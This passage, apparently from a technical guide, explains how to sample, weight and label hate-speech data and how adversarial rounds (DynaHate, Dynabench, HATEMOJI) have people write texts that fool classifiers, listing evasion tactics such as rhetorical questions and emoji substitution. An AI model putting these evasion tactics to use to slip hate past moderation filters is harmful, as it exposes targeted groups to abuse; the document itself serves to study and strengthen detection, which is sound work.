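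Searching for known slurs finds far more hate per item labeled, but it misses hate that uses none of the listed words. It can also fill a dataset with the language habits of a few people. Rahman and colleagues cite a well-known keyword-based dataset in which 31% of tweets are hateful, but one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) adds that keywords may over- or under-represent particular communities, and finds substantial racial bias in all the datasets it tests.

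Rahman and colleagues used classifier scores instead of keywords to choose which tweets to annotate. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older datasets and ran the resulting 25 models on a large random collection of tweets. They then sampled at random from the tweets that at least one model had scored above a threshold. Annotators judged 14.1% of the sampled tweets hateful. Taking only the top-scoring tweets had produced a narrower range of hate. However, all 25 models may give a low score to a new expression that appears in none of the five older datasets.

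In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues found that the 1% of tweets scored highest by the best available classifier contained only 20–40% of the hate in most languages and countries. In 10 of the 12 samples, the missed hateful tweets disproportionately targeted political groups. A dataset built only from high-scoring tweets would therefore miss the same kinds of hate as the old classifier.

### Drawing a mixed sample

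A mixed sample combines posts that are likely to be hateful with random ones. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts in a month, 5,000 of them hateful, and can label 10,000. The platform puts each post in the first group in the table that fits, then samples at random within each group. The numbers are invented, but those for the high-score group match the *HateDay* result.

| Group | Posts | Hateful | Labelled | Hateful posts found | Weight |
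|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High classifier score | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 5 |
| Reported by users | 5,000 | 970 | 1,000 | 194 | 5 |
| Classifier uncertain | 35,000 | 700 | 2,000 | 40 | 17.5 |
| Everything else | 950,000 | 1,330 | 5,000 | 7 | 190 |

The platform finds 641 hateful posts instead of 50. Only seven of them come from the last row, which used half the budget, but those seven represent 1,330 hateful posts, over a quarter of the total, that neither the classifier nor the users had noticed. These posts are the most likely to contain unfamiliar language.

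The weight is the number of posts in a group divided by the number labelled, so it is the number of posts each labelled post represents. Without weights, the estimated share of hateful posts would be 6.4%. Multiplying each count by its weight gives the correct share of 0.5%, or 5,000 in 1,000,000. The detection rate is also too high without weights. The classifier gave high scores to 400 of the 641 hateful posts in the sample (62%), but to only 2,000 of the 5,000 on the platform (40%). Anyone who discards the weights can still train on the posts but can no longer use them to estimate how well a classifier works on the platform.

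The weighted figures still have a margin of error, most of which comes from the seven posts in the last row. If the sample had happened to include ten instead, the estimated total would be 570 higher.

### Letting the model choose what to label

In active learning, a model picks the posts that people label next, learns from their labels, and picks again. One common rule is to choose the posts the model rates most likely to be hateful. Another is to choose the posts it is least certain about, those with an estimated probability of being hateful closest to 0.5. Rahman and colleagues estimate that active learning could have found about 80% of the hateful tweets in their dataset for half the labelling cost. They tested this only on tweets that the 25 older models had already helped select, so their estimate doesn't show that active learning finds hate that all the older models miss.

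OpenAI's 2022 system used both rules and random sampling. The team drew a large random sample of user traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest filter. They chose some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5. To keep the selection varied, they also sampled each type of text in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a type 100 times as common supplied ten times as many examples. This makes the sample less like real traffic, which is another reason to record each text's chance of being selected.

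Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random sampling. Both versions started with 6,000 public examples and went through three rounds, each adding about 2,000 labelled texts from a fresh pool of 500,000. Hateful texts made up 3.09% of those selected by active learning and 0.17% of those selected at random, or about 62 per round compared with three. The filter trained with active learning did better in all eight categories of harmful content, but the size of its gain for hate is uncertain. The test set had about 5,500 texts from user traffic, and if the team chose them at random, only about nine would be hateful.

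Google's ad-safety team needed far fewer human labels. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), a language model first labels many ads using a written description of, for example, clickbait. Software then groups the clickbait ads by similarity, and groups the benign ads separately. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, the software finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts to label. The team uses some of the expert labels to train the model and the rest to test it, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

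They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is how often two raters agree and *c* is how often they would agree by chance. If each rater calls 5% of ads clickbait, they would agree on 90.5% of ads by chance, so agreeing on 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

| Task and model | About 100,000 crowd labels | A few hundred expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
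| Easier task, larger model | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder task, larger model | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Easier task, smaller model | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Harder task, smaller model | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The new method used about 400 training labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, with another 250 and 150 for testing. The smaller model matched its old performance with a tiny fraction of the labels, and the larger one improved a lot. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

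It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing better ads, because experts also replaced crowdworkers, whose labels had a kappa of only 0.59 and 0.41 with the experts', and the share of policy-breaking ads in the training data rose from about 5% to 40%. A fair test of the selection method would also train a model on the same number of expert labels for randomly chosen ads. The method can also miss a new kind of bad ad if the first model labels it and every similar ad as benign, because there is then no pair with opposite labels to send to the experts. Maintainers who use this method should therefore still choose a portion of the ads at random.

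Expert labels are also slow to get. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that Meta's expert reviewers train for about two months and then produce several hundred labels a week. At 300 a week, one reviewer would need about 33 weeks to label 10,000 posts. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) saves expert time by collecting several votes on each image and using split votes to choose which cases experts review. A split vote can also be a sign that the policy needs clearer wording.

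### Labelling the sample and keeping its context

For *HateDay*, three annotators per language or country practised on batches of 100 posts until they agreed well enough. Each then labelled all 20,000 tweets, and the majority decided the final label. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, partly because most of the sample was harmless and almost any group would agree on most harmless tweets.

OpenAI's auditors avoided this problem by checking, in each category, ten texts that annotators had labelled as harmful and ten that the model had rated as probably harmful. Checking the first ten can reveal harmless texts that were labelled as harmful, and checking the second ten can reveal harmful texts that the annotators missed.

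Each post should be stored with its date, source, sampling group, weight and the version of the labelling guidelines, as well as the post it replies to or quotes. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that about 30% of the hateful tweets in one widely used dataset contained "RT", which marks a retweet. Some retweeters were objecting to the hate, but the dataset labels their tweets hateful too.

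### Closed platforms and deleted posts

Researchers used to share Twitter datasets as lists of ID numbers, because the platform's terms did not let them share the text. Other researchers then downloaded the tweets again through a free academic interface. *The End of the Rehydration Era*, by Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues, describes how changes to the platform ended this arrangement. Some old data is available only as totals. *THIS Was Twitter, and Now You Can Study it Too* (2025) covers 14.6 billion tweets from 2013 to 2023, but to protect privacy and comply with Twitter's terms, it provides only figures such as tweets per country, so other researchers cannot use it to relabel the tweets.

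Even when researchers have access, many posts are gone. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) estimates that about 25% of the tweets in its dataset were no longer available. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that 45.6% of the tweets in three bias and hate-speech datasets could not be retrieved, mostly because users had deleted them or Twitter had suspended the accounts.

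Ordinary tweets disappear quickly too. In *Dont Look Away*, Froehling, Weller and Assenmacher tried to retrieve all 15 million tweets from one hour in September 2022, and 31% were unavailable after 196 days. The datasets differ in age, so these figures don't show that hateful tweets disappear faster. But Froehling and colleagues found that different types of tweet disappear at different rates, which can change the mix of posts in a dataset. If a dataset of 1,000 posts loses half of its 100 hateful posts but only a fifth of the rest, its hateful share falls from 10% to 6.5%.

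The remaining text may still be useful. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) re-collected 30 datasets and found that the surviving text was largely representative of the original, although details such as follower counts were not. But those datasets were about news events, and moderators have more reason to remove hate speech. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) shows a conversation that lost half its replies when Twitter suspended one participant.

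The safest solution is to collect posts as they appear. The *HateDay* tweets came from a collection that captured each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, before moderators had much time to act. A maintainer without access to a large platform can look for a partner that has posts from its own users, such as a newspaper with a comment section.

### Protecting users and annotators

Keeping a post after its author has deleted it makes a dataset more complete but may go against the author's wishes. *Privacy in Public* urges researchers to consider what "public" means to the people who post. Tonneau and colleagues replaced all usernames in the tweets they released, but this offers limited protection because anyone can search for the exact wording of a post that is still online. Controlled access to the text is safer, especially for posts that name private individuals.

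Labelling hate can also harm the people who do it. Rahman and colleagues warn that sustained exposure poses health risks, and note that earlier work on hate-speech datasets had largely ignored these risks. Efficient sampling makes the exposure more intense. One post in 200 is hateful in the random sample above, compared with about one in 16 in the mixed sample and one in five in its high-score group. Tonneau and colleagues told their annotators what to expect and let them stop at any time. Maintainers can also shuffle the groups together and cap the number of hateful posts, rather than total posts, that each annotator sees per day.

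## Running adversarial rounds with people and a model in the loop

Sampling finds only what people have already posted, and it works worst on the hate that a classifier misses. In dynamic adversarial data collection, people write such examples themselves. They enter texts on a web page connected to the current classifier, see immediately how it labels each one, and look for texts it gets wrong. The developers then retrain the classifier on these texts, and the writers test the new version in the next round.

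In each round, the writers try to fool a classifier, called the target model. The model error rate is the share of entries it gets wrong. The entries are useful for finding out how a classifier fails and for training it to avoid those failures. A maintainer can't use them to estimate how common a kind of hate is, because they weren't sampled from a platform.

### From "build it, break it, fix it" to Dynabench

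The method borrows from a contest for writing secure software, in which some people build a program and others try to break it. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied it to offensive chat messages. The team trained a BERT classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked paid online workers to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. The team retrained the classifier after every 1,000 messages. From the second round on, a message succeeded only if both the original classifier and the newest one marked it as safe.

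The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The team then let workers reply to an existing conversation, and the score rose to 2.89, even though the workers faced the best classifier so far. "Reading the menu doesn't count", for example, is harmless alone but is a put-down as a reply to someone who has just said they love to read. A low score therefore means that workers have run out of ways to fool the classifier in the format they were given, not that the classifier is hard to fool in general.

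As a control, Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these messages contained a common obscenity, compared with 1–3% of the adversarial ones. A classifier trained on the control messages had an F1 of 0.42 on the adversarial test messages, while one trained on adversarial messages had an F1 of 0.68.

The new classifier did worse on the original Wikipedia comments, with an F1 of 0.78 instead of 0.83. It detected 86% of offensive comments instead of 82% but, going by the published precision and recall, raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. This is probably because the workers wrote only offensive messages. The team added nine harmless messages for every offensive one but took them from ordinary small talk, so the new data had many offensive messages that looked innocent and few or no innocent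 ones that looked offensive. Later projects asked for both kinds of message.

Facebook's researchers turned the method into a public website, which Meta AI announced in September 2020 in *Introducing Dynabench*. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the site's first four tasks, including hate speech. The site shows writers the target model's probabilities and the words that influenced it most, and prompts them to explain why they think it failed. Other people then check the entries.

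It is unclear whether Dynabench still accepts new projects. Facebook handed the code to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, according to a notice on Facebook Research's *Dynabench* page. MLCommons was still updating the code in October 2025. Its *Data-centric ML* page names Dynabench as its working group's platform but lists finding a sustainable funding model among the group's goals. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where Dynabench projects could recruit crowdworkers.

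A team planning rounds today will probably have to host the software itself. The code is open source, and *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) added a tool that builds a task's web pages from a short configuration file. The essential part is simple enough to write from scratch, since it only has to send a text to the classifier and show the answer quickly.

### How a round works

The fullest example for hate speech is *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). The team trained the first target model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, on 468,928 items from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote 41,255 entries in four rounds between September 2020 and January 2021. Later papers usually call the resulting dataset DynaHate.

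1. An annotator writes a text, labels it hateful or not, submits it and sees the target model's answer.
2. From round 2 on, annotators also edit texts just enough to reverse the correct label. They do this without seeing the model's answers.
3. Other annotators check the work. From round 2 on, three to five people check each original text that fooled the model, and one person checks each edited text. They can mark an entry as correct, incorrect or unrealistic.
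4. An expert decides the disputed cases.
5. The team divides the entries into 80% for training, 10% for development (choosing settings) and 10% for testing. About half of each test set comes from annotators whose work appears nowhere else.
6. The team retrains the classifier on the old and new data together, and the result is the next target model.

Vidgen and colleagues hired and trained annotators instead of using crowdworkers because the subject is complex and distressing. Every annotator had a half-day of training, at least one individual session and a short daily meeting, and could message the experts with questions. The team revised the guidelines after each round. In every round, between 8% and 10% of entries went to an expert, which can help others plan how much expert time to book.

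Step 3 of the published procedure has a small gap. It mentions no check, after round 1, on original texts where the model agreed with the annotator's label. If both were wrong, nobody would have noticed.

The edited texts in step 2 form contrast sets, pairs of texts that differ by a small change that reverses the correct label. An annotator might take an attack on a religious group and aim it at "the local council", or keep the group and turn the insult into praise. Classifiers often treat any mention of a group as a sign of hate, because most of their training examples that mention it are hateful. That shortcut fails on a pair where both texts mention the same group, and relying on harsh words fails on a pair where both contain the same insult.

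The instructions changed from round to round.

| Round | Entries | What annotators wrote | Model error rate | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | Anything they thought would fool the model | 54.7% | Not reported |
| 2 | 9,996 | Texts based on 22 suggested tactics; half edited versions | 34.3% | 0.815 |
| 3 | 9,950 | Texts inspired by real hateful posts; half edited versions | 27.8% | 0.55 |
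| 4 | 10,152 | The same, with an assigned target group | 27.7% | 0.52 |

The tactics in round 2 came from earlier research on classifiers' weaknesses. Ten were for writing hateful texts, such as asking a rhetorical question or wrapping an insult in positive words. Twelve were for writing harmless texts that a classifier might flag, such as swearing about a bad day or complaining about a cup. From round 3 on, annotators looked at real hateful posts but had to change them substantially before entering them. In round 4, they searched forums relevant to their assigned group for the subtlest hateful posts and for neutral discussions of the group.

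Rounds 3 and 4 are the better example to follow for a maintainer trying to keep a dataset current. Annotators who rely on their own imagination will mostly write the hate they already know. A sample of recent posts gives them this month's words and topics.

### How much weight to give the new entries

Ten thousand new entries have little effect on training when mixed with 468,928 old ones, so Vidgen and colleagues upsampled them, repeating each new entry several times in the training data. After each round they tried multiples from 1 up to 100 or 200 and kept the one that worked best on the development set. The last column shows how each target model did on the round-4 test set.

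| Target model | New entries added | Copies of each | Approximate share of training data | Macro F1 on round-4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | – | – | 0.609 |
| Second | Round 1 | 5 | 9% | 0.609 |
| Third | Round 2 | 100 | 61% | 0.748 |
| Fourth | Round 3 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.760 |

The shares follow from the sizes of the training sets. Round 2 supplied about 8,000 training entries, and copying each one 100 times produced about 800,000, more than all the public data. The repetition helped modestly. The third target model scored 0.748 on the round-4 test, compared with 0.716 for a classifier trained on the same data without repeats.

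The best multiple was 5, then 100, then 1, so a maintainer has to try several after each round rather than copy any of these numbers. Vidgen and colleagues note that scores typically moved by no more than about 5% across all the settings they tried.

### Did the classifier improve?

Training on the annotators' entries improved the model on the kind of text they wrote, and nearly all of the improvement came from round 2. On the round-4 test, the round-1 entries did not improve macro F1, the round-2 entries raised it by 14 points, and the round-3 entries raised it by one more, about the size of the random variation between training runs.

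That last comparison is slightly unfair to the fourth model, because the round-4 writers were trying to fool that model, not the third. But the round-3 test has the opposite bias, and on it the fourth model scored 0.759 and the third 0.770. So the fourth model did no better on round-3 texts even after training on thousands of them.

A classifier trained only on the 8,000 round-2 training entries scored 0.749 on the round-4 test, almost as high as the fourth target model, which was trained on 468,928 public items and three rounds of new ones. A classifier trained only on the round-1 entries scored 0.524. Round 2 was the first round with suggested tactics, contrast sets and several checks on each text that fooled the model, but nobody has tested which of these led to the higher score.

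The model error rate is harder to interpret than the test scores. It fell by half over the four rounds, and Vidgen and colleagues think this understates the improvement, because annotators got better at fooling classifiers over time. That is plausible, but counting edited texts probably has the opposite effect. The paper's overall error rate, 36.6%, matches the four rounds' average only if these texts are included. They made up half of the entries from round 2 on, and annotators wrote them without seeing the model's answers, so they may well have fooled it less often. Kiela and colleagues give an error rate of 43.9% for the same number of entries, so the way of counting matters. A team that wants to compare rounds should report separate rates for original and edited texts.

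The model's error rate helps with planning. At 54.7%, an annotator needs to write about 1.8 entries for each one the model misclassifies. At 27.7%, it takes about 3.6, so each useful example requires about twice as much writing.

### The HateCheck score

Accuracy on HateCheck, the fixed test suite described earlier, rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the fourth. These figures are less impressive than they look because 69% of HateCheck's items are hateful, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 69%, higher than the first model.

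Vidgen and colleagues caution that HateCheck was not a fully independent check, because the tactics they suggested in round 2 target many of the same weaknesses as its tests. They also found 21 entries that matched HateCheck items once they ignored capitals and punctuation. Two of the paper's four authors had helped to write HateCheck.

The overlap can't explain the whole rise. The second target model was trained only on data from round 1, before anyone had suggested tactics, and it already classified 91% of the hateful items and 67% of the others correctly, or about 84% overall. The overlap matters more for the later gains, which were mostly on non-hateful items, where accuracy rose from 67% to 93%. More than half of the suggested tactics were for non-hateful texts.

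The second model also did worse than the first on non-hateful items, scoring 67%. The round-1 entries were 65% hateful, so the second model may have learned to flag too much, as Dinan and colleagues' classifier did. In later rounds, half of the entries were hateful.

### Signs of trouble

In round 2, some annotators wrote template sentences, changing only the name of the group. They did this because templates covered many groups quickly, and because repeating a pattern that had fooled the model raised their success rate. But a classifier needs only a few copies to learn a pattern, so the rest are wasted. The team banned templates. Searching for entries that become identical when group names are removed would catch most of them on the day they are written.

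Some annotators wrote sentences that no one would post, just to fit their assigned tactic. The team told annotators to focus more on realism, and the real posts in rounds 3 and 4 gave them examples to imitate.

The classifier also learned to recognise individual annotators. If someone writes mostly hateful entries and often uses semicolons, a classifier can learn to treat semicolons as a sign of hate. In round 2, scores were high when the same people had written the training and test entries, and dropped substantially when the team held out some annotators' work. The published scores can be used to track this across rounds, because the development sets contain only annotators who also wrote training entries, while about half of each test set comes from new annotators. The table gives the macro F1 of a classifier trained on one round alone.

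| Round | Familiar annotators only | About half from new annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.922 |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 0.741 |
| 4 | 0.725 | 0.696 |

The gap was eight points in round 2 and only one to three points in later rounds, which suggests that banning templates and using real posts helped. The evidence is inconclusive because the team also used the development sets to decide when to stop training, and the new annotators' entries came from only one to four people per round. Anyone running adversarial rounds should store an annotator ID with each entry, as Vidgen and colleagues did, and hold out some annotators from the start.

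The most worrying sign is the drop in agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement probably fell partly because the texts became more realistic and less blatant. Implicit hostility, which people disagree about more, rose from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4. Vidgen and colleagues point out that 0.55 is still comparable with other hate-speech datasets.

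Doubtful labels do more harm in adversarial data than in an ordinary sample, because when the model is right, a wrong label makes it look as if the annotator has fooled it. Suppose annotators write 1,000 entries and mislabel 50, and the model classifies 80% of texts correctly. It fails on 190 of the 950 correctly labelled entries. It also classifies 40 of the mislabelled entries correctly, but the system counts these as failures. Annotator errors make up 40 of the 230 apparent failures, or 17%, compared with 5% of all entries. If the model's accuracy improves to 90%, there are 95 real failures and 45 false ones, and the share of annotator errors rises to 32%. Each apparent failure therefore needs more checking as the model improves.

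Kiela and colleagues also discuss the risk that annotators tailor their entries to the quirks of one model. They suggest having annotators work against several models with different designs at once, and testing each new classifier on the entries from all rounds so far.

### Aiming a round at a new kind of hate

A classifier trained on four rounds of adversarial data can still fail badly when people start expressing hate in a new way. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) followed the four DynaHate rounds with a study of emoji, *HATEMOJI*. After England lost the Euro 2020 football final, for example, people posted racist emoji about the team's players. A classifier trained on all the DynaHate rounds had an F1 of 0.85 on the older text entries but 0.49 on new entries with emoji.

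They first searched Twitter for two weeks to find out how people used emoji to express hate. They sorted 3,295 tweets into types and wrote a test suite of 3,930 items. One type replaces the name of a group with an emoji. The classifier recognised only 33% of these, though it did well on the same sentences written in words. Another type adds a disgusted face to a neutral sentence such as "My new manager is a woman".

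Ten annotators then ran three weekly rounds and produced 5,912 entries, each with at least one emoji. Two other people checked each entry, and its author then wrote a contrasting version with the opposite label. The model's error rate was over 60% in the first week, higher than in the first round of DynaHate. It fell by 24 percentage points after the first retraining and by only one more after the second.

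The test scores show the same thing. About 2,000 new entries raised F1 on emoji from 0.49 to 0.77, while F1 on older text barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The second and third weeks brought no measurable gain, but the emoji test set has only 593 entries, too few to detect a difference of one or two points.

To keep the classifier from getting worse at other text as it improved on emoji, Kirk and colleagues chose each new version by a score that gave half the weight to the latest test set and half to all earlier ones. This scoring method is easy to copy. But the first two retrained classifiers still had a serious flaw. When neutral sentences like "My new manager is a woman" had no emoji, the classifiers correctly labelled fewer than half of them as not hateful. They had learned that a disgusted face can make such a sentence hateful, but not that the sentence is harmless without it.

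Both projects got most of their benefit from one good round. A maintainer with enough money for four rounds would probably do better to aim each at something different, such as new slang or a newly targeted group, than to spend all four on general attacks against ever stronger versions of the classifier. Kirk and colleagues also warn that annotators run out of ideas and begin to write unrealistic or easy entries, which is another reason to change the target between rounds. Every score here comes from texts that people wrote for the purpose, so the scores don't show how many real posts these gains help with.

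### Using language models to write and check entries

Language models can do some of the writing. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite hateful texts as non-hateful ones and published more than 8,000 pairs. They found its rewrites comparable to those of human annotators. They wanted to train systems that tone down hateful posts, but a maintainer could use the same technique to draft the harmless examples in contrast sets.

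If people write all the hateful texts and a language model writes all the harmless ones, a classifier could score well by learning to recognise the language model's style. To prevent this, the language model should also reword some hateful texts without changing their meaning, and people should write some of the harmless versions. The test set should contain only pairs written by people. A fluent rewrite may also change far more of the sentence than necessary, so that the pair no longer isolates what makes the original hateful.

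Getting a language model to write the hateful half is harder because some recent models refuse, as the 2026 rerun of HateBench showed. The original *HateBench* (2025) also tested classifiers on hateful texts that software had altered by changing characters, words or whole sentences. Software can produce these variants far faster than people can write them. But Dinan and colleagues had already pointed out that a small automatic edit can change a text's meaning in a way that people notice and a weak model does not detect. Some of the variants that appear to evade the classifier will therefore no longer be hateful. If a team keeps only the apparent successes, these mislabelled variants accumulate in the same way as the annotator errors above.

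Language models can also reduce the work of checking labels, but the rule for calling in a person matters a great deal. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which looks for claims worth fact-checking in hate speech, a person labels every item once and a language model labels it three times. A second person decides whenever the model's three answers differ or their majority contradicts the first person. This rule suits adversarial entries well because if a text fools the language model too, the model's label will contradict the author's, and the text will go to a human judge.

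*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) uses a cheaper rule for comments on GitHub, where programmers share code. A language model labels every comment, a second model predicts which labels are probably wrong, and people review only those. This may be good enough for ordinary comments, but it is risky for adversarial entries, which people chose because models get that sort of text wrong. The second model learned to spot errors on ordinary data, and any mistake it fails to flag goes into the dataset with no human check.

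Even when a language model drafts most of the entries, people still have to check that each label is right and that someone might plausibly post the text. They also need to review the entries as a set, because a model can produce hundreds of near-copies of one idea, which is the template problem on a larger scale. Slang that is missing from the model's training data will also be missing from the entries unless someone first collects recent posts and gives them to the model, just as Vidgen and colleagues sent their annotators to real forums.

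## What adversarial rounds improve and what they do not

Most of the gains from adversarial rounds so far have been on tests that people wrote to be difficult. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), for example, describes four rounds in German that produced 10,996 entries and raised a classifier's macro F1 by almost 20 points on both the project's own test set and the German HateCheck. A platform needs to know whether such a classifier also does better on ordinary posts and on posts written after its training data ends.

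Scores on written tests are a poor guide to how well a detector works on real posts. In the *HateDay* study, Tonneau and colleagues found that public detectors had an average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on random tweets. Much of the gap arises because about 69% of the items in the English HateCheck are hateful, compared with 0.7% of the tweets, and a detector that scored texts at random would get roughly those results. But 9.4% is very low for a tool that has to pick out hateful tweets.

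### One round, with workers assigned at random

The cleanest experiment on adversarial data comes from question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a short passage. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool a BERT model, questions that would fool an ELECTRA model, or questions with no model present. All workers drew on the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay. Those who faced a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it and could double their pay. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

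Workers were randomly assigned to face a model or not, so any systematic difference between the groups' questions comes from the model and the bonus. Kaushik and colleagues then made training sets of equal size. The BERT comparison used three sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first had ordinary questions, the second had a random sample of the questions workers wrote against BERT, and the third had only questions that had fooled BERT.

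The table shows how RoBERTa did after training on each set. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over three earlier adversarial tests and over 12 outside datasets. In the last three rows, the training data also included 23,100 existing questions.

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
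| Adversarial, random sample | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Existing + ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Existing + adversarial, random sample | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Existing + adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's score on adversarial tests by about nine points but lowered it on the outside datasets. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave the best score on all 12 outside datasets. One of the 12, DROP, is also adversarial, which favors the adversarial training data. Excluding DROP, RoBERTa's deficit with the random sample grows from 1.3 points to 2.6.

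Of the two adversarial sets, the one limited to questions that fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's scores on the outside datasets by another four or five points and brought no gain on the adversarial tests. A team that runs adversarial rounds should therefore keep correctly labelled entries even when they failed to fool the model, as Vidgen and colleagues did with DynaHate. Mixing in existing data also helped, but RoBERTa trained on existing questions plus those that fooled BERT still scored below the 46.6 it reached with the existing questions alone.

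Workers asked different kinds of questions when a model was present. In a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample of adversarial questions and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked for fewer of them. A model trained on their questions gets fewer of the easy, common cases that fill an ordinary dataset.

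Something similar may have happened with DynaHate. Threats were among the easiest kinds of hate for the target models to detect, with an error rate of about 18%, and annotators wrote 376 of them in round 2 but only 82 in round 4. The instructions also changed between those rounds, so the drop may not be due to the models' strength. Either way, threats matter just as much to a platform when a classifier is good at catching them.

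### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argued that the benefits take longer to appear, and ran 20 rounds to test this. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They used only ten passages to make 20 rounds feasible.

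One group of crowdworkers wrote statements without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. Other workers checked the labels, and the team discarded statements on which they disagreed. For the test set, researchers wrote about 1,000 statements on the same ten passages without a model in the loop.

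After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate. It improved little after that, while the model trained on statements from the retrained-model group kept improving. By round 20, that model was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on statements written against the unchanging model finished between the two. People scored 93.2%.

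Each adversarial statement costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a fair test would compare ten adversarial rounds with 20 ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still judge the adversarial data to be better value.

The gain did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside datasets, all three models did about as well as the model they had started from. The advantage also shrank when the team trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same statements. ALBERT's accuracy was 85.8% with the retrained-model group's data and 83.1% with ordinary data, so the group's data led to 16% fewer errors. This smaller advantage matters to anyone who expects to replace the underlying model before the dataset.

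These results are compatible with those of Kaushik and colleagues. Ordinary writing covers the common cases quickly and then becomes repetitive. Adversarial writing reaches rarer cases but needs many rounds to cover a subject. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 training statements per passage. Hate speech covers far more subjects than ten passages do, so four rounds of 10,000 entries may be closer to the stage when ordinary data still worked better.

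Neither study is about hate speech or accounts for changes in language. The 20 rounds took about a day each and all used the same passages.

### Why more rounds may not keep helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out mathematically what adversarial rounds can guarantee. In their model, a team trains a classifier on ordinary data, and annotators find a representative sample of its errors. The team mixes those errors with the ordinary data in equal parts and trains the next classifier on the mix. Each later round adds an equal part of the latest classifier's errors. After the last round, all the classifiers label each text by majority vote.

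No classifier learns its training data perfectly, so the theory assumes each one misclassifies at most a share ε of its own training mix. In this example, ε is 5% and the first three classifiers are A, B and C.

Classifiers A, B and C each get at most 5% of their training mix wrong. A trains on ordinary posts, and B trains on half ordinary posts and half A's errors. B's mistakes could all fall in one half, so B could repeat up to 10% of A's errors or get up to 10% of ordinary posts wrong. C's mix has three equal parts, so C could get up to 15% of any one part wrong.

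The vote fails only when at least two of the three are wrong about the same post.

| Classifiers wrong together | Largest possible share of posts |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10% of A's 5% = 0.5% |
| A and C | 15% of A's 5% = 0.75% |
| B and C | 15% of B's 10% = 1.5% |
| Any two | 2.75% |

In general the limit is 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε², or 11ε². Shirali and colleagues describe this as an error of order ε², because for small ε the square matters much more than the 11. If ε is 1%, the limit is about 0.1%.

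This guarantee applies to the vote. Classifier C alone could be wrong on 15% of ordinary posts, three times the limit for A, because ordinary posts make up only a third of C's training mix. These figures are worst cases. But most projects, including DynaHate, release the latest classifier rather than a vote, and the theory does not guarantee that it will be better on ordinary posts than the first one.

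Adding rounds weakens the protection against old mistakes. Once the mix has 20 equal parts, each part is 5% of it, so a new classifier can misclassify every example from an earlier round and still meet the 5% target. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds a team runs and however it weights them, there are cases in which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8.

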